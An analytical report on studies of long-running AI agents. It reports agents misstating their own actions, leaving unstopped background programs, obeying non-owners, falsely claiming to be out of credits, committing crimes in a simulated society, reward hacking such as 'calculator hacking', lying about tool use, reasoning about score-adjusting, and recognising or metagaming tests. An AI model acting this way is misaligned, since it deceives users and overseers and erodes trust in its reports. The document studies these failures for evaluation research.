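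Gemini 3 Pro has also misjudged how its computer works. During a chess game, it seemed to infer that a human was operating the machine for it, and that this person was slowing down and needed coffee.

### Dates and simulations

Agents in the Village have held odd beliefs about time. At one point they convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. Gemini 3 Pro distrusted the date and thought it was in a "simulated 2025".

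Gemini 3 Pro's doubts that its environment was real probably came from its training data, which stops at a certain date. A model may take unfamiliar events after that date for fiction. But companies release models months after the data ends, and people use them long after release, so a model should expect the date to be later than anything it remembers. Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought included the line "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The day and the date were both right, so the agent had read its prompt correctly and was wrong only in concluding that it was in a simulation.

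The agent's wording may not be entirely its own. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that the visible reasoning of both Gemini agents is a summary by a smaller model playing the agent, because the tone changed suddenly and some entries began with remarks about being asked to act as Gemini. The phrase "in this simulation" could then come from the summariser. But the confusion also appeared elsewhere, and by then other agents in the Village often suspected a test too. Researchers have measured how often models express such suspicions in tests, but Tekofsky doesn't give a rate for the Village.

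Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the agent is assuming. A Village agent that thinks someone is studying it is right. An agent that suspects part of its setting is staged would have been right in Project Vend, where its "email" tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without saying so. But either agent would be wrong to conclude that nobody can be hurt, because Project Vend's customers were real employees and the Village's agents write to real charities.

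An agent has little reason to treat people carelessly, even when it has good grounds to suspect that it is in a simulation. Suppose it is 95% sure of this and is about to email an invented claim to 100 people. It should still expect five real people to receive the claim. If it is in a simulation, it loses almost nothing by checking the claim first. The argument is weaker when caution could do harm, for example when an agent refuses urgent work because it thinks the request is a trick.

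A suspicion is also useful only if the agent checks it sensibly. The shop agent became suspicious of Andon Labs because an employee correctly told it that Sarah didn't exist. It would have done better to search its messages for the supposed conversation with her.

### Agents of Chaos

In the study *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to find weaknesses in six agents. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used the OpenClaw scaffold and had email accounts and persistent memory files they could edit. Each agent had its own virtual machine, so the researchers could check its reports against the files, mailboxes and running processes.

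Agents' reports of their own actions were often wrong. When a researcher asked Ash to delete a confidential email, Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset the mail program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had deleted its own access to the mailbox instead of the message, apparently because it didn't distinguish between the mail program and the email account.

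In another case, Ash said it had deleted its record of a researcher. It had removed the name from its memory files, but the conversation was still in its context window, and Ash later showed that it knew who the person was. Ash accurately explained the difference between the two kinds of memory, but too late to prevent the misunderstanding.

Agents also misjudged the effects of their own actions. A researcher asked Ash to keep a file up to date and watch it for changes. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, reported "Setup Complete!" and left both running on its owner's machine. When asked, it could describe the risks of such programs, but it didn't stop these two.

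Some promises failed because nothing in the system could carry them out. Ash declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who spoke to it, because the scaffold gave it no way to ignore a message. Mira announced that it had learned to refuse a certain kind of request, but the researchers couldn't find the new rule in its memory files, so a later session would probably have known nothing about it.

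Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. It started posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's and took about six minutes to recover. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene.

Quinn's case shows that an agent can lack the information it needs to report correctly. When Quinn answered questions about Hong Kong politics, the model provider's service repeatedly cut off the replies with an "unknown error". When a researcher asked for help with one of these errors, Quinn began answering the original question again. Researchers should check which error messages a scaffold passes to the model before criticising an agent for ignoring them.

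These cases show that such mismatches occur, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures, people started most of the agents' actions, and several users shared an agent, against OpenClaw's advice. Many of the clearest mismatches involve Ash, which runs on Kimi K2.5, but this doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 is less reliable than Claude Opus 4.6, because the researchers didn't give every agent the same tests.

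### Who the agents took for their owner

Each agent had a single owner, who was named in its configuration. The agents could use this information. One agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for someone it didn't trust, although it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. But Doug and another agent, Mira, also carried out most of the file operations that another researcher requested, even though they hadn't asked their owner and he did not appear to benefit.

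The agent Ash spent over an hour promising to leave a Discord server because a researcher wanted it gone. When Ash's owner said that the server belonged to Ash, it immediately agreed to stay. Ash evidently gave its owner's word more weight, but it hadn't consulted him. The study concludes that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully. It describes the agents as lacking a *stakeholder model*, a consistent idea of whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe to each.

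Who Ash took to be its owner also depended on the channel. In one channel, it recognised him by his account's permanent ID. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation, it relied mostly on the display name and tone.

The researchers think better engineering could fix some of these problems, for example by putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. They consider it a more fundamental problem that a model receives its instructions and everything it reads as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably verify who wrote a message, even if the prompt states who the owner is.

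### Which failures have faded

Failures of perception have declined the most. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the Village's chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a virtual museum, while Sonnet 3.7 played 8 matches and made 8 exhibits. Tekofsky attributes the difference to more reliable and effective actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro still misclicks, but it is the same model as in 2025, so its record doesn't show whether newer models have improved. Fabrications such as o3's budget also seem to have become rarer, at least in OpenAI's models.

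The evidence on whether models' inferences have improved is mixed. In June 2026, most of the other agents rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro's theory about an adversary, whereas the agents of 2025 had accepted o3's list. This may not show progress, because the staff had told the 2026 agents that Gemini was struggling and asked them to stay with what they thought was "logical and real", while nobody had given the 2025 agents a similar warning about o3. Gemini 3.1 Pro can still jump to conclusions. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which a language model wrote, the model once declared an emergency over an alarming-looking change to shared code, though it then took the blame. Unfounded beliefs about simulations became more common in late 2025, possibly because newer models know more about how companies test them.

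There is little sign that memory failures have faded. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote a correction in its own favour, and Mira, which ran on a model released in 2026, apparently didn't save its new rule. A more capable model may write better notes, but it still depends on what the scaffold stores and what earlier sessions saved. Researchers could test for progress by giving several newer models Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory from mid-June 2026 and counting how many test the network connection before accepting that an enemy controls it.

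## What deployment shows about preferences

Researchers can't check an agent's preference directly, the way they can check its belief about a file. They have to infer the preference from what the agent says or does, and either can be misleading.

### Preferences and habits

A *stated preference* is what an agent says it wants, and a *revealed preference* is one that researchers infer from its choices. People's stated preferences often differ from their revealed ones. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks for the same gap in language models by comparing the general principles they state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Those scenarios are imaginary, so a decision has no consequences for the model. In the experiments of *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the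 same task.

Training can also affect stated preferences directly. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them, though he doesn't know how this came about.

A *habit* is something an agent does regularly without favouring the result over an alternative. If Claude agents really do say "genuinely" more often than other agents, that is probably a habit, since nobody would expect them to give anything up for the chance to say it. Four tests help to tell a preference from a habit or an accident:

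- *Recurrence.* Fresh instances with empty memories show the same pattern.
- *Rewording.* The pattern survives changes to the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.
- *Cost.* The agent keeps choosing the same thing when it has to give up money, time or progress.
- *Menu.* The pattern doesn't depend on the scaffold, or on which tools and options the researchers happened to supply.

Short experiments show why the last two are hard to pass. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models choosing investments with a single token are mostly consistent, but that some choices also depend on an option's position in the list and on the other options. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tests cost by letting models enter four rooms with different reading material. In one version, the room with a model's favourite subject cost ten times as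 much as the one with its least favourite. The paper argues that a model which still picks the favourite about a quarter of the time is showing a preference, because a model that cared only about cost would almost never go there. But a model that picked rooms at random would also go there a quarter of the time. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the prices affected the model's other choices.

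### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, in repeated cycles, without giving them a task. In each cycle, the model could reason, use its tools and write a closing note with reflections and plans, which it received in the next cycle. It could save, search and delete memory entries, and message a human operator, who answered but didn't start conversations. It couldn't run code. In the prompt, Szeider described the model as a "task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it could do what it wanted and had to choose for itself what to explore.

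Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles. Szeider sorted them into three patterns, which he calls systematic production, methodological self-inquiry and recursive conceptualization.

| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
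| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent read about ant colonies and devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent. It worked out when the algorithm would be stable, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by tracing the code in its reasoning. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It reread its description of itself instead, and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result". An Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, compared itself to a jazz improvisation, and ended by reflecting on limited time after the operator mentioned being mortal.

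No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep running after the session.

The agreement between runs is probably not due to chance. If each run had landed on a pattern at random, in the overall proportions of 7, 4 and 7, a model's three runs would all match about 13% of the time, since (7/18)³ + (4/18)³ + (7/18)³ ≈ 0.13. Three or more of the six models would then match in all their runs only about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the runs were independent and the labels are right, and neither is certain. Szeider set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0 for GPT-5 and to no more than 0.2 for the others, so a model's three runs may have been close to copies. However, Grok 4 also ran at 0, and its three runs all followed different patterns. The labels also overlap, since the Grok run that counts as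 a project was an attempt to engineer emotions as memory functions.

The study offers less evidence on the other tests. Every run used the same prompt, and the agents had nothing to give up. They also had little to do except write and talk to the operator, who may have influenced them. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, which invites an agent to investigate itself. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run and Opus 4.1 sent 7.7, while o3 sent 0.7, so the most introspective models also received the most human input. OpenLife's six agents also had no assigned task, but they had more tools and twelve weeks, and they turned to essays, music and animation.

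### Free weeks in the AI Village

The weeks when the AI Village's agents chose their own goals are a partial menu test, because some of the same models had a whole computer to use there. The accounts below again come from AI Digest's model-written timeline.

Opus 4.1, which philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs, behaved quite differently in the Village. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that it spent a free week in August 2025 on Sudoku, largely trying to prove that the puzzle websites were broken. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records that in October it compared online course providers, then made a timeline of AI history and a document on AI ethics. Its tendency towards self-examination therefore seems to depend a good deal on having only a notebook and someone to talk to. GPT-5 and o3 built things in both settings, but so did nearly every agent in the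 Village, so their consistency is weak evidence about OpenAI's models in particular.

Even in a free week, staff sent the agents an opening message, and it often contained a hint.

| Free week | In the opening message | What agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No documents, spreadsheets or bug reports | Computer-generated art (Sonnet 4.5), an archive of AI papers (GPT-5), a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day (o3) |
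| December 2025 | Pick something new; as a side-quest, clear your inbox, since people have written to you | Philosophical letters to people (Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5), clearing the inbox (GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) |
| February 2026 | Sonnet 3.7 is about to retire after 293 days in the Village; keep working and don't wait | A time capsule, a handbook, a history of the Village, 52 essays (Sonnet 4.6) |

The December week is weak evidence that Claude likes philosophy and GPT likes administration. In the opening message, which AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reproduces, staff suggested the GPT agents' goal and mentioned the correspondents that the Claude agents wrote to. The two groups' different responses to the same message are still of some interest.

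Sonnet 4.6 is the closest to a fresh instance here. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that it joined the Village during the February week and immediately began writing essays about cooperation between agents. It had no history of its own to continue, but the agents already there were busy documenting the Village, and it may have copied them. Starting several new instances of Sonnet 4.6 in an empty chat would show whether they write essays without other agents to copy.

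Some agents decline to choose. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents a $5 payment card to spend however they wished. Seven refused, and the three that spent the money all gave it to charity. The researchers saw this as an encouraging sign of generosity. But three agents is a very small sample, and the money was a gift they had little other use for. An agent donating money it needed for its own model calls would be better evidence.

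### Spreadsheets, sabotage and being caught

Tekofsky reports that GPT-5 and o3 repeatedly neglected the Village's assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. She found that GPT-5.2 hadn't done this by the end of 2025. But in January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, all the GPT agents left to run an infrastructure team for the election, according to the project's newsletter, AI Village. GPT-5.2 was presumably among them.

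This pattern does better than most on the test of whether agents give something up for a preference, because the agents gave up progress on the goal that staff had set. They gave up nothing else, since the Village doesn't reward success. The pattern has appeared in several models, but in only one instance of each, and those instances share a chat. Some of o3's interest in spreadsheets also came from a false memory. AI Digest records that o3 searched its browser history for a spreadsheet during a week when it was supposed to be playing games, and kept searching through the free week that followed. Staff told it that the spreadsheet had never existed, and o3 then created a "reconstructed" version. When staff ruled out spreadsheets in October, GPT-5 moved to archiving papers and checking each file's integrity. "Habit of keeping records" describes this better than "preference for spreadsheets".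 Researchers could learn more by giving new instances an assigned goal, with and without a spreadsheet program, and comparing how much time they spend on the goal.

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a case that looks more like a moral preference. Twelve agents had to build a role-playing game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die. Any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day and had to smuggle a reference to eggs into the game. The others could vote out anyone they suspected. When Sonnet 4.6 became saboteur, it refused and called its decision ethical. In its reasoning, it also mentioned that the others might vote it out, which would stop it from working on the game. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both became saboteurs again later in the game and played along without hesitation.

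The refusal did not recur, even within the same two instances. Sonnet 4.5 may simply have imitated Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 gave up nothing it had shown signs of wanting when it refused, and the conflict came from the rules, which punished a discovered saboteur by excluding it from the main task. If AI Digest repeated the game without the vote, an agent with an ethical objection should still refuse, while one that only wanted to keep building should accept.

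The claim about Claude Opus 5 is more striking but has less evidence behind it. During a summer goal in which agents tried to maximise a score, many reasoned about adjusting the scoring. AI Village says that Opus 5 was unusual for "actively preferring goals where it can be caught", which presumably means goals where others could detect cheating. The newsletter gives an example but no count, so we can't apply any of the four tests. An agent that valued honest work might choose such goals, but so might one that believed it was under evaluation and wanted to look honest. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask fresh instances to choose between pairs of goals that differ only in whether anyone can check the result and in the score, which would be higher for the goal that nobody can check. They would also need to vary whether the agents had reason to think someone was reading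 their reasoning.

### Spiritual language between agents

In the second phase of Project Vend, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Anthropic gave its shop agent Claudius a boss agent called Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the two spent nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" and "infinite perfection". In the published excerpt, they use these phrases to celebrate business results: $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. The agents seem to have been congratulating each other in increasingly grand language.

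Anthropic had already described something similar in its 2025 welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, in a section on conversations between copies of the model. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up such conversations recalls that they all followed much the same course. They turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to escalating gratitude, and finally to what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic describes this state as an *attractor*, meaning that conversations that start in different places tend to end there. According to a forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, close to 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies reach it.

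The pattern also appears when the model has a task, but much less often. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's finding that models entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated behavioural evaluations, even though these evaluations gave them tasks or roles, some of them harmful. Anthropic said it hadn't intentionally trained for this behaviour.

Spiritual behaviour also appears in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), conversations by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a spiritual or purely symbolic phase within the first half and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the phases, so it labelled some of its own conversations. Newer models may show less of this behaviour. *Section 5*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos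 Preview, lists a reduction in it.

This pattern passes the recurrence test more clearly than any other in this section. It passes the rewording test only in part, because it still appears when agents have assigned tasks instead of open conversation, but much less often. Nobody has tested whether agents would give something up to continue, and two shop agents may have had little else to do at night. The menu test is the main problem. When two copies of an agreeable model have to keep answering each other, each can endorse the last message and go slightly further, so the conversation can escalate without either copy choosing that outcome. Act I doesn't provide evidence on this point because people took part throughout. Researchers could give each agent a way to end the conversation or switch to other work, and see how many stay.

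### Emergence World

*Emergence World*, the study of Emergence AI's first five simulated worlds, comes closest to a controlled comparison of what models choose in a society. Four worlds each had ten agents running on a single model, with a different model in each world, and the fifth world mixed all four models. The map, roles, tools, rules and starting funds were the same. Agents earned credits by pitching their achievements to one another and needed credits to recharge their energy. An agent died if its energy reached zero. At the town hall, agents could propose rules, which passed if 70% of agents supported them.

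| World | Crimes | Alive after 15 days | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 of 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% of actions | 10 of 10 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% of actions | None; all dead within four days | Few proposals, high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% of actions | None | None |
| Mixed | 237 crimes | 3 of 10 | More than any other world, around 55% in favour |

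Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons. The paper's text gives totals only for Claude's world and the mixed one, so the other rows give rates. The counts need some caution because one agent has 28 arsons in a table and 56 in a later passage, and another agent's three crimes include a threat, which the definition leaves out. Press reports differ further. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gives 683 crimes for Gemini's world and says that only Claude's world kept its whole population, but all ten Gemini agents also survived.

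Giving agents tools for arson and theft encourages them to use both, and the prompts added to that encouragement. Each agent had to maintain an "Influence" level, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it, before adding that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like guidance for playing a role. The conflict mediator agent had instructions to use "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist had instructions to "take what you can". In Grok's world, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator within hours of the start, and the mediator immediately hit back.

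The researchers included these tools to create moral dilemmas, and they treat the agents' use of them as a key observation. Every agent saw the prohibitions in both the prompt and the tool descriptions. All the worlds had the same tools, so the tools alone can't explain why Gemini's agents committed crimes throughout and Claude's committed none. This is a good defence of the comparison between models, but it doesn't show what Gemini's agents would do without a labelled arson tool. Emergence AI could find out more by removing punching from the list of ways to gain influence and describing the tools neutrally.

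The researchers ran every configuration several times and report one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. This helps with the recurrence test, but they don't state how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. They don't claim to rank the models. They chose cheaper models over flagships, and the Grok version they used doesn't reason before it acts.

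The mixed world shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its neighbours. Grok agents' crime rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4% there. One explanation is that Grok agents tend to retaliate, so a single punch can start a long feud among ten of them but not among three with calmer neighbours. That tendency would not imply a preference for violence. Gemini agents' rate fell only from 5.3% to 4.2%, so their behaviour looks more stable. Yet two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, and the third, which had the conflict mediator's role, committed three. Neither the model nor the role explains that gap, but the agents' separate histories may.

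Claude's agents also changed. The agent Kade committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home and the library twice, and Kade responded with a threat and two thefts from that agent. These were its only offences in 4,122 actions.

Claude's clean record also covers only actions taken with tools labelled as criminal. The researchers checked the agents' messages against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in Claude's world where an agent that still had credits claimed to have run out and asked for more. The mixed world had 7, Grok's had 4 and Gemini's had 3. These counts can't be compared as rates, because a claim sent to five agents counts five times and Grok's agents died early. They suggest that Claude's agents avoided the forbidden tools more than they avoided unfair gains.

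The 98% approval in Claude's world is just as hard to interpret. It may not reflect a strong preference for agreement, even though the prompt had told agents not to vote for everything, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had voted for it. The 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each, so voting usually seems to have ended before the last few agents took part. Some of them might have voted against. The deaths of GPT-5-mini's agents don't show that the agents were indifferent to survival. They used few of the tools and never voted, and they may simply have failed to manage their energy.

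### From preferences to interests

A system has interests only if events can go well or badly for it. On some philosophical accounts, a being benefits simply by getting what it prefers, which is why *AI Revealed Preferences* mentions that preferences may support claims about AI welfare. On other accounts, nothing is good or bad for a system without feelings. None of the patterns above passes all four tests, so they are weak evidence of interests even on the first kind of account.

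Passing the tests wouldn't show whether an agent minds the outcome either. Every fresh copy of a chess program tries to win from any opening, and will give up its queen to do so, but few people think that losing is bad for it. The tests do help predict what an agent will do when its instructions don't specify what to do.

Asking the agents doesn't solve the problem. Szeider had each of his six models continue all 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). When continuing their own histories, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 rated themselves at 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.3. But Grok 4 averaged 9.3 when it continued Sonnet 4's histories, so its answer evidently depended on which model's history it was given. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for all the behaviour he saw, and he does not claim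 that the models are conscious.

The same caution applies to evidence that an AI system lacks interests. Szeider's agents never complained, but their prompt had told them to enjoy themselves, and developers can train a model not to complain. Better evidence would connect an agent's choices with its internal states. For example, researchers could look for an internal pattern that appears before an agent refuses a task across many prompts, then suppress it to see whether the refusals stop. According to *Section 5*, Anthropic has begun to examine patterns linked to emotion in Claude Mythos Preview, including during episodes of what it calls distress-driven reward hacking. This work could show that a state resembling distress affects what a model does, but it could not show whether the model feels distress.

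## Comparing deployment findings with benchmark results

Anyone choosing a model for months of unattended work will find many benchmark scores but few, if any, accounts of deployments, and the two often disagree. A model with excellent scores may run a shop badly, and a model may fail a web-browsing test only because a CAPTCHA blocked it.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

To build a benchmark, researchers usually have to specify every task exactly and write a program that checks the answer. This also makes the tasks easy to train for, because developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for such training. Keeping the test questions secret helps only a little if the model has practised on many similar ones.

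Benchmarks also leave out most of the complications of real work, such as unclear instructions and unexpected events. Even when a task comes from real work, the automatic check may be too lenient. Many of the software fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not satisfy the software's maintainers. In a separate preprint, several members of Kapoor's team found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

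Reliability matters more as a job gets longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and every step has to succeed. It will finish a five-step job 77% of the time, a 20-step job 36% of the time and a 50-step job 8% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents repair some of their mistakes but write others into their memory, so the success rate in a long deployment could be higher or lower than these figures.

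Benchmark scores can also underestimate what an agent could do with a large budget. A benchmark needs many tasks, so its designers tend to keep each one short and cheap. The iPhone trial cost about $1,000, and a hundred tasks of that size would cost $100,000 for every model tested. A hundred projects like Carlini's compiler would cost $2 million.

Incidental obstacles also lower benchmark scores. If an agent would otherwise complete 90% of a set of 100 website tasks, but 30 of them begin with a CAPTCHA it can't solve, it will score about 63, which is 90% of the remaining 70. In an open-world evaluation, a person would solve the CAPTCHAs, and the researchers could fix other faults after a dry run. A corrected benchmark may take months to appear.

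These errors go in opposite directions, so there is no standard correction to apply to a score. Overstatement matters more when the question is how well an agent will serve an ordinary customer, and understatement matters more when the question is what a determined spammer could achieve.

### What deployment studies give up

A deployment avoids some of these problems, but its results are hard to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who called benchmarking the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success over half a century. Benchmarks let researchers who had never met test their methods on the same tasks and see at once whether one was better, but the AI Village does not allow this kind of comparison.

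Ranking models is hard too. Suppose shops run by model A earn $200 a month more on average than shops run by model B, but each model's earnings vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about $400. If earnings follow a normal distribution, the chance that model A comes out ahead depends heavily on the number of runs.

| Runs of each model | Chance that model A has the higher average |
|---|---|
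| 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 30 | 97% |

A single run of each is not much better than tossing a coin, and most deployment studies have only a single run of each.

The internet also changes between runs. An agent that builds a compiler next year may find more compilers written by other agents online than Carlini's did. Judging the result of a deployment often takes an expert, while a program can check the result of a benchmark.

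Kapoor and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary. Researchers can use open-world evaluations to find tasks that agents still fail, then turn those tasks into benchmarks. OpenAI took a different approach and tried to make a controlled test out of real use.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a replay method that OpenAI published in June 2026 to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers start by having the new model write the next reply in randomly chosen recent conversations.

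1. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
2. Fix a written definition of each kind of misbehaviour, have another model count the cases, and use the resulting rate as the forecast.
3. After release, apply the same definitions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and deceptive actions, such as lying about having used a tool. The new models didn't respond in all of the study's 1.3 million conversations, because some were real traffic that the researchers used to check the forecasts.

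The main result is that replay was better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts" at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. The challenging prompts are messages from real use that had already led a model to misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%.

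These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for replay and 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts. The 13 cases come from three releases and cover only forbidden content, because the challenging prompts don't test for deceptive actions. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no violations from any model and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, replay got 9 out of 10 right and the challenging prompts got 7. The researchers made their forecasts before seeing the outcomes for only one release, GPT-5.4, which accounts for four of the 13 cases. Replay got all four right and the challenging prompts got two. Replay is probably the better guide, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

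The size of the forecast errors matters as much as their direction. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 and an average factor of 1.75. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, ten million replies would contain about 1,000 cases, and a forecast with the average error would predict either 1,750 or about 570. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but too rough to detect a 30% improvement.

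Some errors were much larger. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns compare the error of the replay forecast with that of assuming nothing would change from GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
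| Advice on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

*Calculator hacking* is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers say their audit would have found it before release had the method existed then. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, replay underestimated how often calculator hacking occurred by a factor of 21.

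The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They had generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves customers, and they say they have since corrected this. They estimate that if the replay had matched the product perfectly, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

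On average, replay's forecasts scored no better than assuming nothing would change, although they came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and replay came closer in eight of them. This comparison favours replay, because a no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which categories they will be. Still, replay could predict a new problem, which a no-change forecast never will.

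The researchers were unusually open about their forecasts. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before release, and improved ones on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes that had both made replay look better than it was, and they say the corrected comparison with the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation.

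OpenAI ran this study itself. It chose the categories and used its own models to do the counting, and outsiders can't inspect the private conversations. They can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with the private conversations, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time. An independent group could therefore publish its own rough forecast before a release.

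Replay also can't show how a model's behavior changes over weeks, because the new model's mistakes never build up. For example, it would miss how the Village agents gradually drifted into making false claims in their emails. Using several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in OpenAI's preliminary trials, but those trials used chats, where a model doesn't spend a month rewriting its own memory as an agent can.

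OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this. Results from a March deployment and a June deployment would therefore probably differ somewhat even if the model stayed the same.

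### How often models can tell they are in a test

The same researchers measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. First, they gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Second, they searched the chain of thought for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends). Third, they searched the chain of thought for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want to see.

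| What GPT-5.2 was working on | Transcript judged to be a test | Remarked on being in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 17% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |

The coding rows are the most useful for anyone who reads logs. GPT-5.2 never remarked on being in an alignment test while doing SWE-bench, so searching the logs for "this must be a test" would have found nothing. Yet a copy of the model recognised every transcript as a test, and in 29% of cases the working model had reasoned about how someone would judge it.

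The first measure is limited because the copy sees the finished transcript and is asked directly whether it is a test. The measure therefore shows whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether the working model had considered the possibility. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In the 5% of real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

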